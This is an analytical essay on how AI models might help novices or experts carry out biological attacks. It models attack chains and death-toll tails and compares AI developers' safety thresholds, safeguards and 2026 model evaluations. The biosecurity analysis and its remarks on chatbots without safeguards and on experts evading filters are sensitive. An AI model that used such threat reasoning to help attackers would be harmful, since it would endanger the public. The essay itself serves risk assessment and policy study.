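States have done far more harm with biological weapons than terrorists have. Millett and Snyder-Beattie count 18 cases of actual or possible use by states between 1915 and 2000. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one led to a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. In *Bioterrorism*, Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022) found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total and injured 806.

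### How little the record can show

Even the basic counts are uncertain. The Combating Terrorism Center counted 38 biological attacks in the same database and years for which Tin and colleagues counted 33. A different database, which Tin and another team used in 2023, lists 123 biological events between 1990 and 2020, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. Its injury count is much lower than the first database's, mainly because the Oregon attack happened before 1990.

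The figures for Tokyo differ even more. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* gives 5,500 non-fatal injuries for the subway attack. Tin and colleagues report that Iraq had the highest average in the database used in 2023, at about 47 non-fatal injuries per event, so that database can't have more than about 1,900 for all 40 of its Japanese events. The gap probably depends on whether a database includes everyone who went to hospital or only people with clear signs of poisoning.

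The number of independent cases is smaller than the number of attacks. Tin and colleagues count 33 attacks, 21 of them in the US, and link most of the US attacks to a single suspect. In the figures Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, the anthrax letters were the only biological terrorism that killed anyone between 1972 and 2014. Even if novices were responsible for four out of five fatal attacks in the long run, there would be a one-in-five chance that the only one so far was an expert's.

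The record is even less informative about epidemics. The Combating Terrorism Center found no evidence that terrorists had ever caused mass casualties with a contagious disease. If the chance of such an attack were 6 percent a year, 50 years would pass without one only about 5 percent of the time, so the record is evidence against rates much higher than that. But we can't use it to distinguish between the rates in Righetti's model, which are 0.15 percent a year today and 1.05 percent with AI. Even at the higher rate, 50 years would pass without an epidemic attack about 59 percent of the time.

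### Why long chains favour powerful attackers

With so few cases, much of the argument about skilled attackers relies on theory. Sandberg and Nelson's 2020 paper, *Who Should We Fear More*, models an attack as a chain of N steps, all of which the attacker must complete. Attackers differ in power, which covers money, staff and equipment as well as expertise. The model makes three assumptions:

- Power follows a power law, so a few actors are very powerful and most are weak.
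- An actor's chance of completing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero to near certainty.
- The steps are independent, so the chance of completing all of them is the chance of completing one, raised to the power N.

Suppose actors are sorted into bands, each twice as powerful as the one below and with a quarter as many people. Suppose also that, among weak actors, doubling their power doubles the chance of completing each step. If an attack takes N steps, moving up one band multiplies the number of successful attacks by (2^N)/4. With one step, the number halves, because the fall in population outweighs the gain in ability. With three steps it doubles, and with ten it rises 256-fold.

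This growth has to stop because no one's chance of success can exceed 100 percent. Actors who already complete nearly every step gain almost nothing from more power, while each band still has only a quarter as many people as the one below it. Most successful attacks therefore come from actors between the weakest and the most powerful, and these actors are more powerful when an attack requires more steps.

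We can calculate where the peak lies if we assume that the chance of completing a step is x/(x + c), where x is an actor's power and c is the power that gives a 50 percent chance. This curve is S-shaped when power is on a logarithmic scale. The number of successful attacks from each band is then proportional to x^(−2) × (x/(x + c))^N, which is highest when x = c(N/2 − 1).

| Steps | Power of the likeliest attacker | Their chance of completing each step | Actors with at least that much power, for every 100 with power c or more |
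|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4c | 80% | 6 |
| 6 | 2c | 67% | 25 |
| 4 | c | 50% | 100 |
| 3 | 0.5c | 33% | 400 |
| 2 | the weakest actors | near zero | everyone |

The exact numbers depend on the curve and on how quickly actors become rarer as their power increases. If powerful actors were less rare, for example, they would remain the most likely attackers in shorter chains. The model also leaves out differences in intent and severity, so it can indicate who is likely to carry out an attack but not who would do the most harm.

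### What happens when steps disappear

An example with two groups shows how suddenly the likely attacker can change. Suppose powerful actors make 100 attempts and have an 80 percent chance of succeeding at each step, while weak actors make 100,000 attempts and have a 20 percent chance.

| Steps | Successes by powerful actors | Successes by weak actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17 | 0.3 | 2% |
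| 6 | 26 | 6 | 20% |
| 5 | 33 | 32 | 49% |
| 4 | 41 | 160 | 80% |
| 3 | 51 | 800 | 94% |

Removing a step multiplies weak actors' successes by five but powerful actors' successes by only 1.25. Cutting the number of steps from eight to three therefore increases weak actors' successes more than 3,000-fold, while roughly tripling those of powerful actors.

AI is more likely to make steps easier than to remove them. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) use Sandberg and Nelson's model to argue that easier steps in effect shorten the chain. ESM3 is an AI model for designing proteins, and a small version is free to download. They judged that ESM3 might make four of seven steps easier, though they call their judgements subjective. They were replying to Peppin and colleagues, who had argued that today's biological tools are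 unlikely to add much to the real danger.

In the two-group example, modest gains at several steps can help weak actors about as much as removing one step. If their chance of success rose from 20 to 30 percent at four of the six steps, their overall successes would rise about fivefold, from 6 to 32. If the same help raised powerful actors' chance from 80 to 90 percent at those steps, their successes would rise from 26 to 42. Powerful actors would still be the likelier attackers, but weak actors would account for 26 of the added successes and powerful actors for 16.

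This calculation assumes that the steps are about equally hard. When one is much harder than the rest, help with the others can achieve only so much, because no one's overall chance of success can exceed their chance at the hardest step. Suppose powerful actors complete an extra step half the time and weak actors complete it once in 100,000 tries. Even if every other step disappeared, the weak actors' 100,000 attempts would produce one success, compared with 50 for the powerful actors.

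*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) makes the same point about tests of AI. Very large gains at the stages that depend on information might barely raise the overall chance of success as long as the physical stages remain very hard. A tenfold gain at one stage multiplies the overall chance by ten, but the result may still be tiny.

A hard step favours powerful actors only if they are much better at it. If everyone had a 1 percent chance of completing the extra step, there would be a hundredth as many attacks, but each group's share would stay the same. In the example, weak actors make 1,000 times as many attempts, so powerful actors are certain to remain the more likely attackers only if they are more than 1,000 times as likely to complete the hard step.

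### Montague's case that one step will stay hard

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Montague, then at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argues that biotechnology has eased the early steps of developing a new biological agent that could cause a global catastrophe, but not the hardest one. The developer would have to learn how the agent behaves in the outside world, which Montague considers tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps.

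Montague expects that AI will not reduce this obstacle either, because the obstacle is a lack of real-world data, which no amount of intelligence can replace. Individuals and very small groups could not afford the work. States could, but they mostly have easier ways to wage war. The main threat would therefore be medium-sized organisations with an ideology that favours mass killing, such as Aum Shinrikyo. Montague concludes that governments should put less effort into controlling access to biotechnology and more into intelligence gathering that could detect a large development programme.

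If Montague is right about the size of the gap, the greater number of weak actors does not matter for new agents. But the figures are judgements rather than measurements, and a step that takes 10,000 times as much work does not necessarily make a weak actor 10,000 times less likely to succeed. The claim about AI is also a forecast, and it is more plausible for a chatbot that gives advice than for systems that could plan and run experiments themselves.

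A larger limitation is that Montague's argument mostly leaves aside known diseases. Montague accepts that they are dangerous but expects them to do much less harm because doctors and governments already know how to respond. But novice thresholds concern known weapons, and so does Righetti's model, in which an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average. The argument is therefore a reason to doubt that novices could increase the maximum possible harm, but not to doubt that they could cause a smaller disaster.

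Montague also appears to reverse the main finding of *Who Should We Fear More*, the paper under criticism. Montague's introduction says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak actors, taken together, "represent the bulk of the danger". According to their abstract, the likely perpetrator is a powerful actor, and weak actors become the more likely perpetrators only as the number of steps falls. Montague may have thought that technology had already reduced the number of steps enough, and thanks both Sandberg and Nelson for comments on earlier versions. Even so, the introduction presents a conditional result as their overall conclusion.

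The mistake makes the two papers seem further apart than they are. Both conclude that powerful actors are the main concern when an attack is hard. Montague adds a reason to think that some attacks will stay hard, whatever happens to the other steps.

### Whether the past is a fair guide

A defender of the actor-pool argument can reply that experts dominate past attacks because only they could succeed. Amodei makes this point about educated terrorists. If AI gives others the ability, that pattern may not continue. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes this view and concludes that most of the future risk comes from the many people with few resources. In Righetti's model, for example, AI cuts experts' share of attacks from about three-quarters to a fifth.

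This reply is sound but incomplete. If every successful attacker so far was an expert, that could also be because experts are far more inclined to attack, in which case helping novices would change little. Looking only at successful attacks isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Failed and feeble attempts are more informative. The 2023 data show only 0.15 deaths per biological event, so almost all attempts killed nobody. The Combating Terrorism Center reports that lone actors have been fairly adept with biological agents, but only crude ones. It treats scientists who turn to terrorism as a separate category, partly to cover a possibility with few precedents. People with limited ability have clearly tried to use biological weapons. That fits the idea that a lack of skill has held some attackers back, although many of them never wanted to kill large numbers of people.

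Chemical weapons are a rough comparison, because simple ones require less training than biological weapons. Tin and colleagues found 434 chemical events, about three and a half times the number of biological ones. The chemical events killed 965 people, compared with 19 for the biological events. We would expect this pattern if a lower skill barrier lets more people attack successfully, as the actor-pool argument holds. But chemical weapons are also easier to aim and act faster, so attackers would probably prefer them even if both kinds required the same skill.

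The selection effect also makes the record a poor guide to severity. The Combating Terrorism Center believes that the anthrax letters were meant at least partly to frighten and disrupt. If so, the attacker may have been able to kill many more people. A skilled person trying to kill as many people as possible might do far more damage than any terrorist has so far, and the record would contain no sign of it. A critic can therefore accept that past attacks are weak evidence of who will attack in future, and still argue that experts' attacks would be much worse.

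### How severity could outweigh numbers

The severity of attacks is probably heavy-tailed, so a few extreme events account for most of the harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use an estimate from earlier research on chemical and biological terrorism, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an attack about three times rarer. The chance that an attack kills at least d people is then d^(−0.5), which is 10 percent for 100 deaths and 1 percent for 10,000.

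Suppose that this rule holds up to a maximum of M deaths per attack. The average death toll is then √M, which is the integral of d^(−0.5) from 1 to M divided by the integral of d^(−1.5) over the same range. If M is 1 million, attacks kill 1,000 people on average, and about 90 percent of expected deaths come from the fewer than 1 percent of attacks that kill more than 10,000.

The average therefore depends mainly on the ceiling, which might be much higher for experts than for novices. Suppose that novices complete 20 attacks for every one by an expert, and that no novice attack can kill more than 10,000 people. Those 20 attacks would kill an average of 100 people each, or 2,000 in total.

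| Ceiling for an expert's attack | Expected deaths from one expert attack | Experts' share of all expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (same as novices) | 100 | 5% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 33% |
| 4 million | 2,000 | 50% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 83% |

Under this rule, experts cause more deaths than novices if the ratio of their ceiling to the novices' ceiling is greater than the square of the ratio of novice attacks to expert attacks. With 20 novice attacks for every expert attack, the experts' ceiling must be more than 400 times as high. In Righetti's AI scenario, most of the added harm would come through experts if their attacks were about seven times as deadly as novices' attacks, and that would require a ceiling only about 50 times as high. A difference of that size could reverse the break-even comparison between novice and expert uplift even if intent and success stayed the same.

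One estimate from Righetti's reviewers has, at its low end, a hundredfold difference in average deaths between experts' and novices' attacks. For that difference to arise, the maximum death toll would have to be 10,000 times as high for experts as for novices. If an expert's worst possible attack killed all 8 billion people, a novice's could kill no more than 800,000. Such a gap is conceivable, but it requires that experts could cause near-extinction and that novices could not start a major pandemic.

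The rule fits biological terrorism badly if it covers every recorded attack. It would predict about ten attacks with at least ten deaths each among the 33 in Tin and colleagues' data, but all 33 together killed only nine people. At most, it can describe the few attacks that kill anyone. Millett and Snyder-Beattie apply it to one attack a year to estimate the risk of extinction, which is far more often than fatal attacks have occurred. They call this extrapolation naive and use it only for rough comparisons. The distribution of deaths could still have a heavy tail, but nine deaths are too few to measure its shape.

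Heavy tails can also strengthen the actor-pool argument. If novices and experts face the same ceiling, each additional attack is another chance of an extreme event. Under the same rule without a ceiling, the deadliest of ten attacks would typically kill about 220 people, and the deadliest of 100 would kill about 21,000, nearly 100 times as many. The severity objection therefore holds only if experts have a higher ceiling, which a heavy tail alone does not imply.

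How much higher it is probably depends on the weapon. Montague observes that the attacker's means of delivery limit the damage from an agent that does not spread by itself. A state or a wealthy group therefore has a clear advantage with such agents. Once a contagious disease is spreading, its course depends mainly on the disease and the public-health response, whoever started it. A novice who managed to start an epidemic might therefore cause as many deaths as an expert using the same disease. The expert's advantage would be the ability to choose or create something worse, which Montague thinks only large organisations could acquire.

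State programmes have for decades used the latest science to try to design agents unlike any in nature. Millett and Snyder-Beattie describe this record, though they found no evidence that any state had directly aimed for human extinction. AI that helped such programmes, or a group like Aum, could make the worst possible attacks even worse. This is the main reason to think that help to experts might deserve the earlier threshold.

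As Sandbrink suggested, specialised design tools seem likely to raise the ceiling for experts first. Qureshi and colleagues think that people with enough biological expertise could already misuse ESM3, but they also suggest that a chatbot stripped of its safeguards could supply much of the knowledge that novices lack. If so, novices might soon reach the higher ceiling too. In the last row of the table, experts cause 83 percent of expected deaths because only they can reach a ceiling of 100 million. If novices could also reach it, their 20 attacks would cause an expected 200,000 deaths, compared with 10,000 from the expert's one attack, and the experts' share would fall back to 5 percent.

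## Whether the argument settles which threshold comes first

Putting help to novices first could mean that it adds the most harm, that it is the first dangerous ability to appear as models improve, or that safeguards can best prevent it. The actor-pool argument directly concerns only the amount of harm. Developers don't choose the order in which their models gain abilities, so the order of the thresholds in a framework is partly a forecast about AI, and that forecast can't be made by counting possible attackers. Safeguards may also do little to prevent a danger that adds a great deal of harm.

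### Why a larger pool can support either order

*Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, compares six companies' frameworks as they stood in May 2025. It found that all six had a version of the same threshold, which concerned whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon, compared with other available resources. Help to low-skilled people was also the only kind of uplift that everyone agreed was important to measure.

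The companies agreed less about who these people were. Amazon's threshold covered anyone not an expert in the subject, which could include a physicist with a doctorate. Google DeepMind's covered a "low-resourced actor", which fits a poor expert but not a rich novice. Meta's covered small groups with low or moderate skill.

They also put the same kinds of help in different tiers. The table compares Anthropic's current policy with OpenAI's published tiers and with Microsoft's as of May 2025.

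| Who gets help, and with what | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, known weapon | No threshold | No threshold | Medium |
| Person with a basic technical education, known weapon | Lower | High | High |
| Low-skilled person, known weapon | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | Critical |
| Expert, novel weapon | Higher | Critical, if highly dangerous | High, or Critical if highly dangerous |

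OpenAI and Anthropic set a lower threshold for help to novices with known weapons than for help to experts with novel ones. In Microsoft's framework, some help to experts with known weapons was enough for the Medium tier, while help to low-skilled people did not count until the Critical tier. The companies disagree less than these labels suggest, because the "medium-skilled" person in Microsoft's High tier has a science or engineering education and so is a novice by the definition used here and by Anthropic's. All three companies put help to that person with a known weapon below the most dangerous help to experts. Microsoft differed mainly in adding an earlier tier for experts and a later one for people with less education.

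A large pool of possible attackers can justify putting either threshold first, depending on what the tiers are for. In Righetti's model, at today's intent rates, raising the chance of laboratory success by one percentage point adds about 150 expected deaths a year from attacks by biologists with doctorates, 780 from attacks by science graduates, and 2,600 from attacks by the 200 million other people who could afford an attempt. If tiers rank abilities by how much harm a given amount of help would do, help to the least skilled belongs at the top, where Microsoft put it.

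But the same numbers are also a reason to protect against such help early, which suggests putting it in a low tier. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches High until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. A danger in the lower tier therefore gets protection sooner, but not necessarily the strongest protection. Pool size alone can't determine whether the larger danger should have the earlier trigger or the stricter safeguards.

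Microsoft's order also makes sense as a forecast, because people with less skill need more help from a model. In Righetti's AI scenario, laboratory success rises by 20 percentage points for the biologists, 10 for the graduates and about one for everyone else. At today's intent rates, those gains add about 2,900, 7,800 and 2,500 expected deaths a year, respectively. The graduates account for the largest increase because there are many of them and a model can still help them a good deal. This supports setting a threshold at their level, but it depends on a guess about how much each group would gain.

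OpenAI's highest tier, Critical, also covers a model connected to equipment that could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. The user's skill would then hardly matter, and the actor pool could include almost anyone with access to the system. The tier therefore covers an extreme form of wider access as well as a higher ceiling.

### The wording now in force

Anthropic's current policy, in force since 8 July 2026, keeps help to novices with known weapons as the lower threshold. Its higher threshold has changed considerably since the Forum's comparison. In 2025 the higher threshold concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and greatly speeding up their existing work could have been enough to meet it.

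The higher threshold now concerns a model that could substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to design and deploy a novel weapon. Anthropic's example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. The weapon would also have to be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern".

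The higher threshold is broader in one respect, because the attackers no longer have to belong to a state. But helping them work faster or helping them with a known weapon is no longer enough. An AI system could therefore be very useful to a skilled team without reaching this threshold.

OpenAI's tiers may change soon, because the company is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is doing so because models are approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. OpenAI's August announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covered cybersecurity, monitoring and training, and did not mention the biological tiers.

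OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra described the model as the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said the company was working on a framework to codify its new safety practices. The biological wording from April 2025 therefore appears to still be in force, though it may soon be replaced.

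### Whether a novice threshold warns too late

Some critics argue that experts will benefit from AI before novices do, so a novice threshold will be crossed too late to serve as a warning. Experts can make use of a model's improvements in biology because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, whereas novices need a model that can make up for much more of what they lack. By the time novices succeed in a laboratory, experts may have had help from the same model, or an earlier one, for years. A developer that waited for a novice to succeed could release several increasingly dangerous models in the meantime.

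Experts gained more than novices in OpenAI's written test, which is weak evidence for this account. We would also expect experts to benefit earlier from tools that give good advice but need someone to check it. A model that could run the whole project by itself might help both groups at about the same time.

In Righetti's model, doubling experts' laboratory success adds about 2,900 expected deaths a year. If AI gave experts that help two years before it helped novices, and safeguards began only when it helped novices, the delay would add about 5,900 expected deaths. Help to the two non-expert groups adds about 10,300 a year at today's intent rates, so missing the early help to experts would be about as bad as responding to novice uplift seven months late, or nearly six years late if experts' attacks were ten times as deadly. This calculation assumes that safeguards would have prevented all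 the added harm, which is too optimistic, especially for experts.

#### Experts who need no help

Righetti's model includes about 120,000 biologists who would fail in the laboratory today and might benefit from AI's help. They are not covered by the common reply that AI would add little to the danger experts pose, because many can already do the work and may already have a laboratory. That reply is true of the most capable experts, but even those who would succeed without AI might use it to attempt something worse.

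#### The difficulty of measuring expert uplift

Expert uplift is also harder to measure. Novices with almost no laboratory experience are fairly similar, so researchers can divide them at random and expect two comparable groups. A scientist three years out of a doctorate and a laboratory head with 20 years' experience may both be experts but perform very differently on the same task.

A crossover trial would avoid some of this difficulty. Each expert would do one task with the internet alone and a similar task with AI, with half of them starting with AI, so researchers could compare each person's two results. The tasks would have to be equally hard, and experts might use what they learned in the first task on the second, but neither problem seems bad enough to make the trial useless. With about 100 experts, ordinary random assignment might also work. If help to experts is hard to measure,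 that is a reason to make expert thresholds less precise, and perhaps to spend more on trials, but it is a poor reason to have no early warning for experts.

#### Acting before the threshold

The strongest reply to the objection is that developers need not wait for a novice to succeed. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI was increasing its safety testing because it expected its next models to reach the High tier. The AI news site gentic.news notes that Anthropic had introduced stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 that year while still uncertain whether the model had reached the threshold. Both companies acted before the Active Site trial had produced any results.

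It is hard to know how large such a margin should be. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for tests with a margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model. In 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on rough predictions instead, and thought that doing so posed little risk while abilities improved smoothly. A margin is least reliable when abilities improve suddenly, as they could if a model overcame the hardest step in a long chain.

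A margin wide enough to cover experts would in effect be an expert threshold. If experts benefit two years before novices, a developer that wants to protect against both has to act two years before novices benefit. It would be clearer to include an explicit expert threshold in the framework, because a margin intended for errors in novice tests might be too narrow to cover experts.

Safeguards triggered by help to novices can also protect against experts. Anthropic's lower threshold depends on help to people with basic technical backgrounds. But once a model reaches it, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that no individual user or relatively small team will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and that includes an expert working alone. If a model reaches the novice threshold early, experts may therefore face the same restrictions as novices from the start, however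 well those restrictions work against them.

### People with partial training

Dividing people into novices and experts leaves out many who have useful skills but could not complete a project alone, such as laboratory technicians, biology graduates with some practical experience and scientists with doctorates in neighbouring fields. Righetti's count of experts excludes about three-quarters of US biology doctorates. The same method would put this excluded group at a few hundred thousand people worldwide.

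AI may help these people more than it helps either novices or the best experts, because they often lack only one or two things. Suppose a project has six steps. A novice has a 30 percent chance of completing each one, and a partly trained person has a 90 percent chance at five steps but only 10 percent at the sixth. If AI raises every chance below 50 percent to 50 percent, the results are as follows:

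| Person | Overall success without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.07% | 1.6% | 1.5 points |
| Partly trained | 5.9% | 29.5% | 23.6 points |
| Expert, 90% at every step | 53% | 53% | None |

If novices and partly trained people were equally likely to make an attempt, and their attacks were equally severe, novices would have to be about 16 times as numerous to add the same harm. They probably are, since Righetti counts 20 million science graduates. But if partly trained people were three times as likely to make an attempt, novices would have to outnumber them by about 47 to one. If there are a few hundred thousand partly trained people, the actual ratio is so close to this that no one can be sure which group would add more harm.

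The current thresholds cover some of these people. OpenAI's definition of a novice, for example, could include a biology graduate. The Frontier Model Forum notes that some frameworks distinguish people with no scientific background, a general technical education or an advanced biology degree, because each might need a different kind of help. Microsoft tried to make this distinction with a separate tier for people with a technical education.

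Tests can still miss people who have some training but not enough. Active Site limited participants to two weeks' hands-on experience, which makes its results easier to interpret, but such people are near the bottom of the range that the thresholds cover. If developers test only people with so little experience, they will learn when AI can replace nearly all practical training. AI may be able to fill a single gap in a more experienced person's training well before then. Trials that also recruited technicians and biology graduates would give an earlier warning without requiring a new threshold.

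### Groups that fall between the thresholds

Focusing on lone actors leaves a similar gap for organisations. A group can divide the work, buy equipment and recruit people with the skills it lacks, so its members' individual qualifications are a poor guide to what it can do.

Suppose a group like Aum Shinrikyo wanted help with a known weapon. Its scientists would have more than the basic technical backgrounds described in Anthropic's lower threshold, and help with a known weapon would not count towards the higher one. A model that helped the group but was too difficult for novices to use would therefore reach neither threshold. Microsoft's Medium tier, however, would have covered at least the group's most qualified members.

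This gap would matter little if AI became able to help such groups and novices at about the same time, but more if the two were years apart. An organised group would probably also be better able than a lone actor to turn advice into an attack.

State programmes are harder still to fit into an argument about numbers. There are very few of them, so helping one more adds almost nothing to the pool, but the harm from each could be enormous. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. It warns that access to the full abilities of advanced AI could speed up that work. The size of the novice population and tests on volunteers are of little use for estimating this danger.

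### What safeguards can best prevent

Sandbrink's practical argument for starting with novices was that controls on access work best against unsophisticated attackers. Anthropic's policy fits that view. At the lower threshold, Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will keep meeting the standard it recommends for the whole industry. It states no such expectation for the higher threshold, where its recommended standard includes safeguards that even a well-funded and well-staffed attacker would be unlikely to defeat reliably.

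For the higher threshold, Anthropic instead plans to cover more uses of AI with protections at least as strong as its existing ones. It also plans to identify the most worrying threats and recommend ways for governments to detect and respond to them. These measures are sensible, but they depend much more on people outside the company.

Anthropic points out that experts' dangerous requests can resemble legitimate research. A filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many scientists with good reasons for asking. At launch, Claude Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had since cut these blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. Most of the original blocks were evidently not worth keeping, and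 the remaining ones still hinder virologists and toxicologists.

Vetting users is another way to reduce that burden. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This should keep out most novices, who have no such organisation to apply through. It offers less protection against a malicious insider at a legitimate laboratory, which is what the Justice Department believed the anthrax attacker was.

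Safeguards against skilled people still have some use, however. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support weapons development. The case suggests that skilled people seek this kind of help and that a company can sometimes detect them. But the cases a company detects don't show how many others it missed.

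How well safeguards work against each group can matter as much as how much harm each group adds. In Righetti's scenario at today's intent rates, non-experts add about 3.5 times as much harm as experts. If safeguards stopped 80 percent of the added attacks by non-experts and 20 percent of those by experts, they would prevent about 8,200 expected deaths a year from non-experts' attacks and 600 from experts' attacks. Experts' attacks would have to be about 14 times as deadly as the scenario assumes for safeguards to prevent as many deaths from experts as from non-experts, although 3.5 times would be enough for the two groups to add equal harm.

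Those percentages are only illustrative, but they show how a company could reasonably start with novices, based on what it can do, even if experts caused more of the added harm. If safeguards against experts work badly, governments also have a reason to concentrate on skilled attackers, and a developer may have a reason to delay releasing a model that would greatly help those attackers.

### How Anthropic applied the tiers in 2026

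In recent system cards, Anthropic calls the lower threshold CB-1 and the higher one CB-2. In its September 2026 card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached CB-1. It had reached the same conclusion about the more powerful Claude Mythos 5.1 earlier that month. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one.

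In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic already called the CB-2 decision "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That might well have been enough to reach the 2025 version of the higher threshold, which concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. Under the current wording, Mythos 5 remained below the threshold.

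In November, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's description of an exercise in which teams with relevant expertise used the model for two research scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the other.

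That would be a large saving, since 15 working days is more than seven times as long as 16 hours. Graders and participants estimated how long the work would otherwise have taken, and they may have been wrong. But even if they overestimated by a factor of two or three, the model made skilled people much faster.

However, no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new an idea was or relied on research that was only loosely relevant. Such errors of judgement matter a great deal for CB-2, which is about replacing world-leading specialists. The same model can therefore provide considerable uplift to experts and still fall well short of that threshold.

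Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, but wanted Anthropic to explain what result would have counted as reaching it. He also doubted that this kind of test would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. His doubt seems reasonable, because we can learn little from a series of modest improvements about how close a model is to overcoming its remaining weakness.

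Uncertain evidence also tends to favour the conclusion that a model has not crossed a threshold, as gentic.news argues. The site suggests intermediate warning levels, which would need less evidence. This uncertainty mattered less for Mythos 5 because Anthropic introduced protections aimed at both thresholds anyway. An intermediate level would still give outsiders a clearer account of what the model could do for experts. Microsoft's Medium tier was a level of this kind, and a model that could significantly help well-resourced attackers would probably have reached it.
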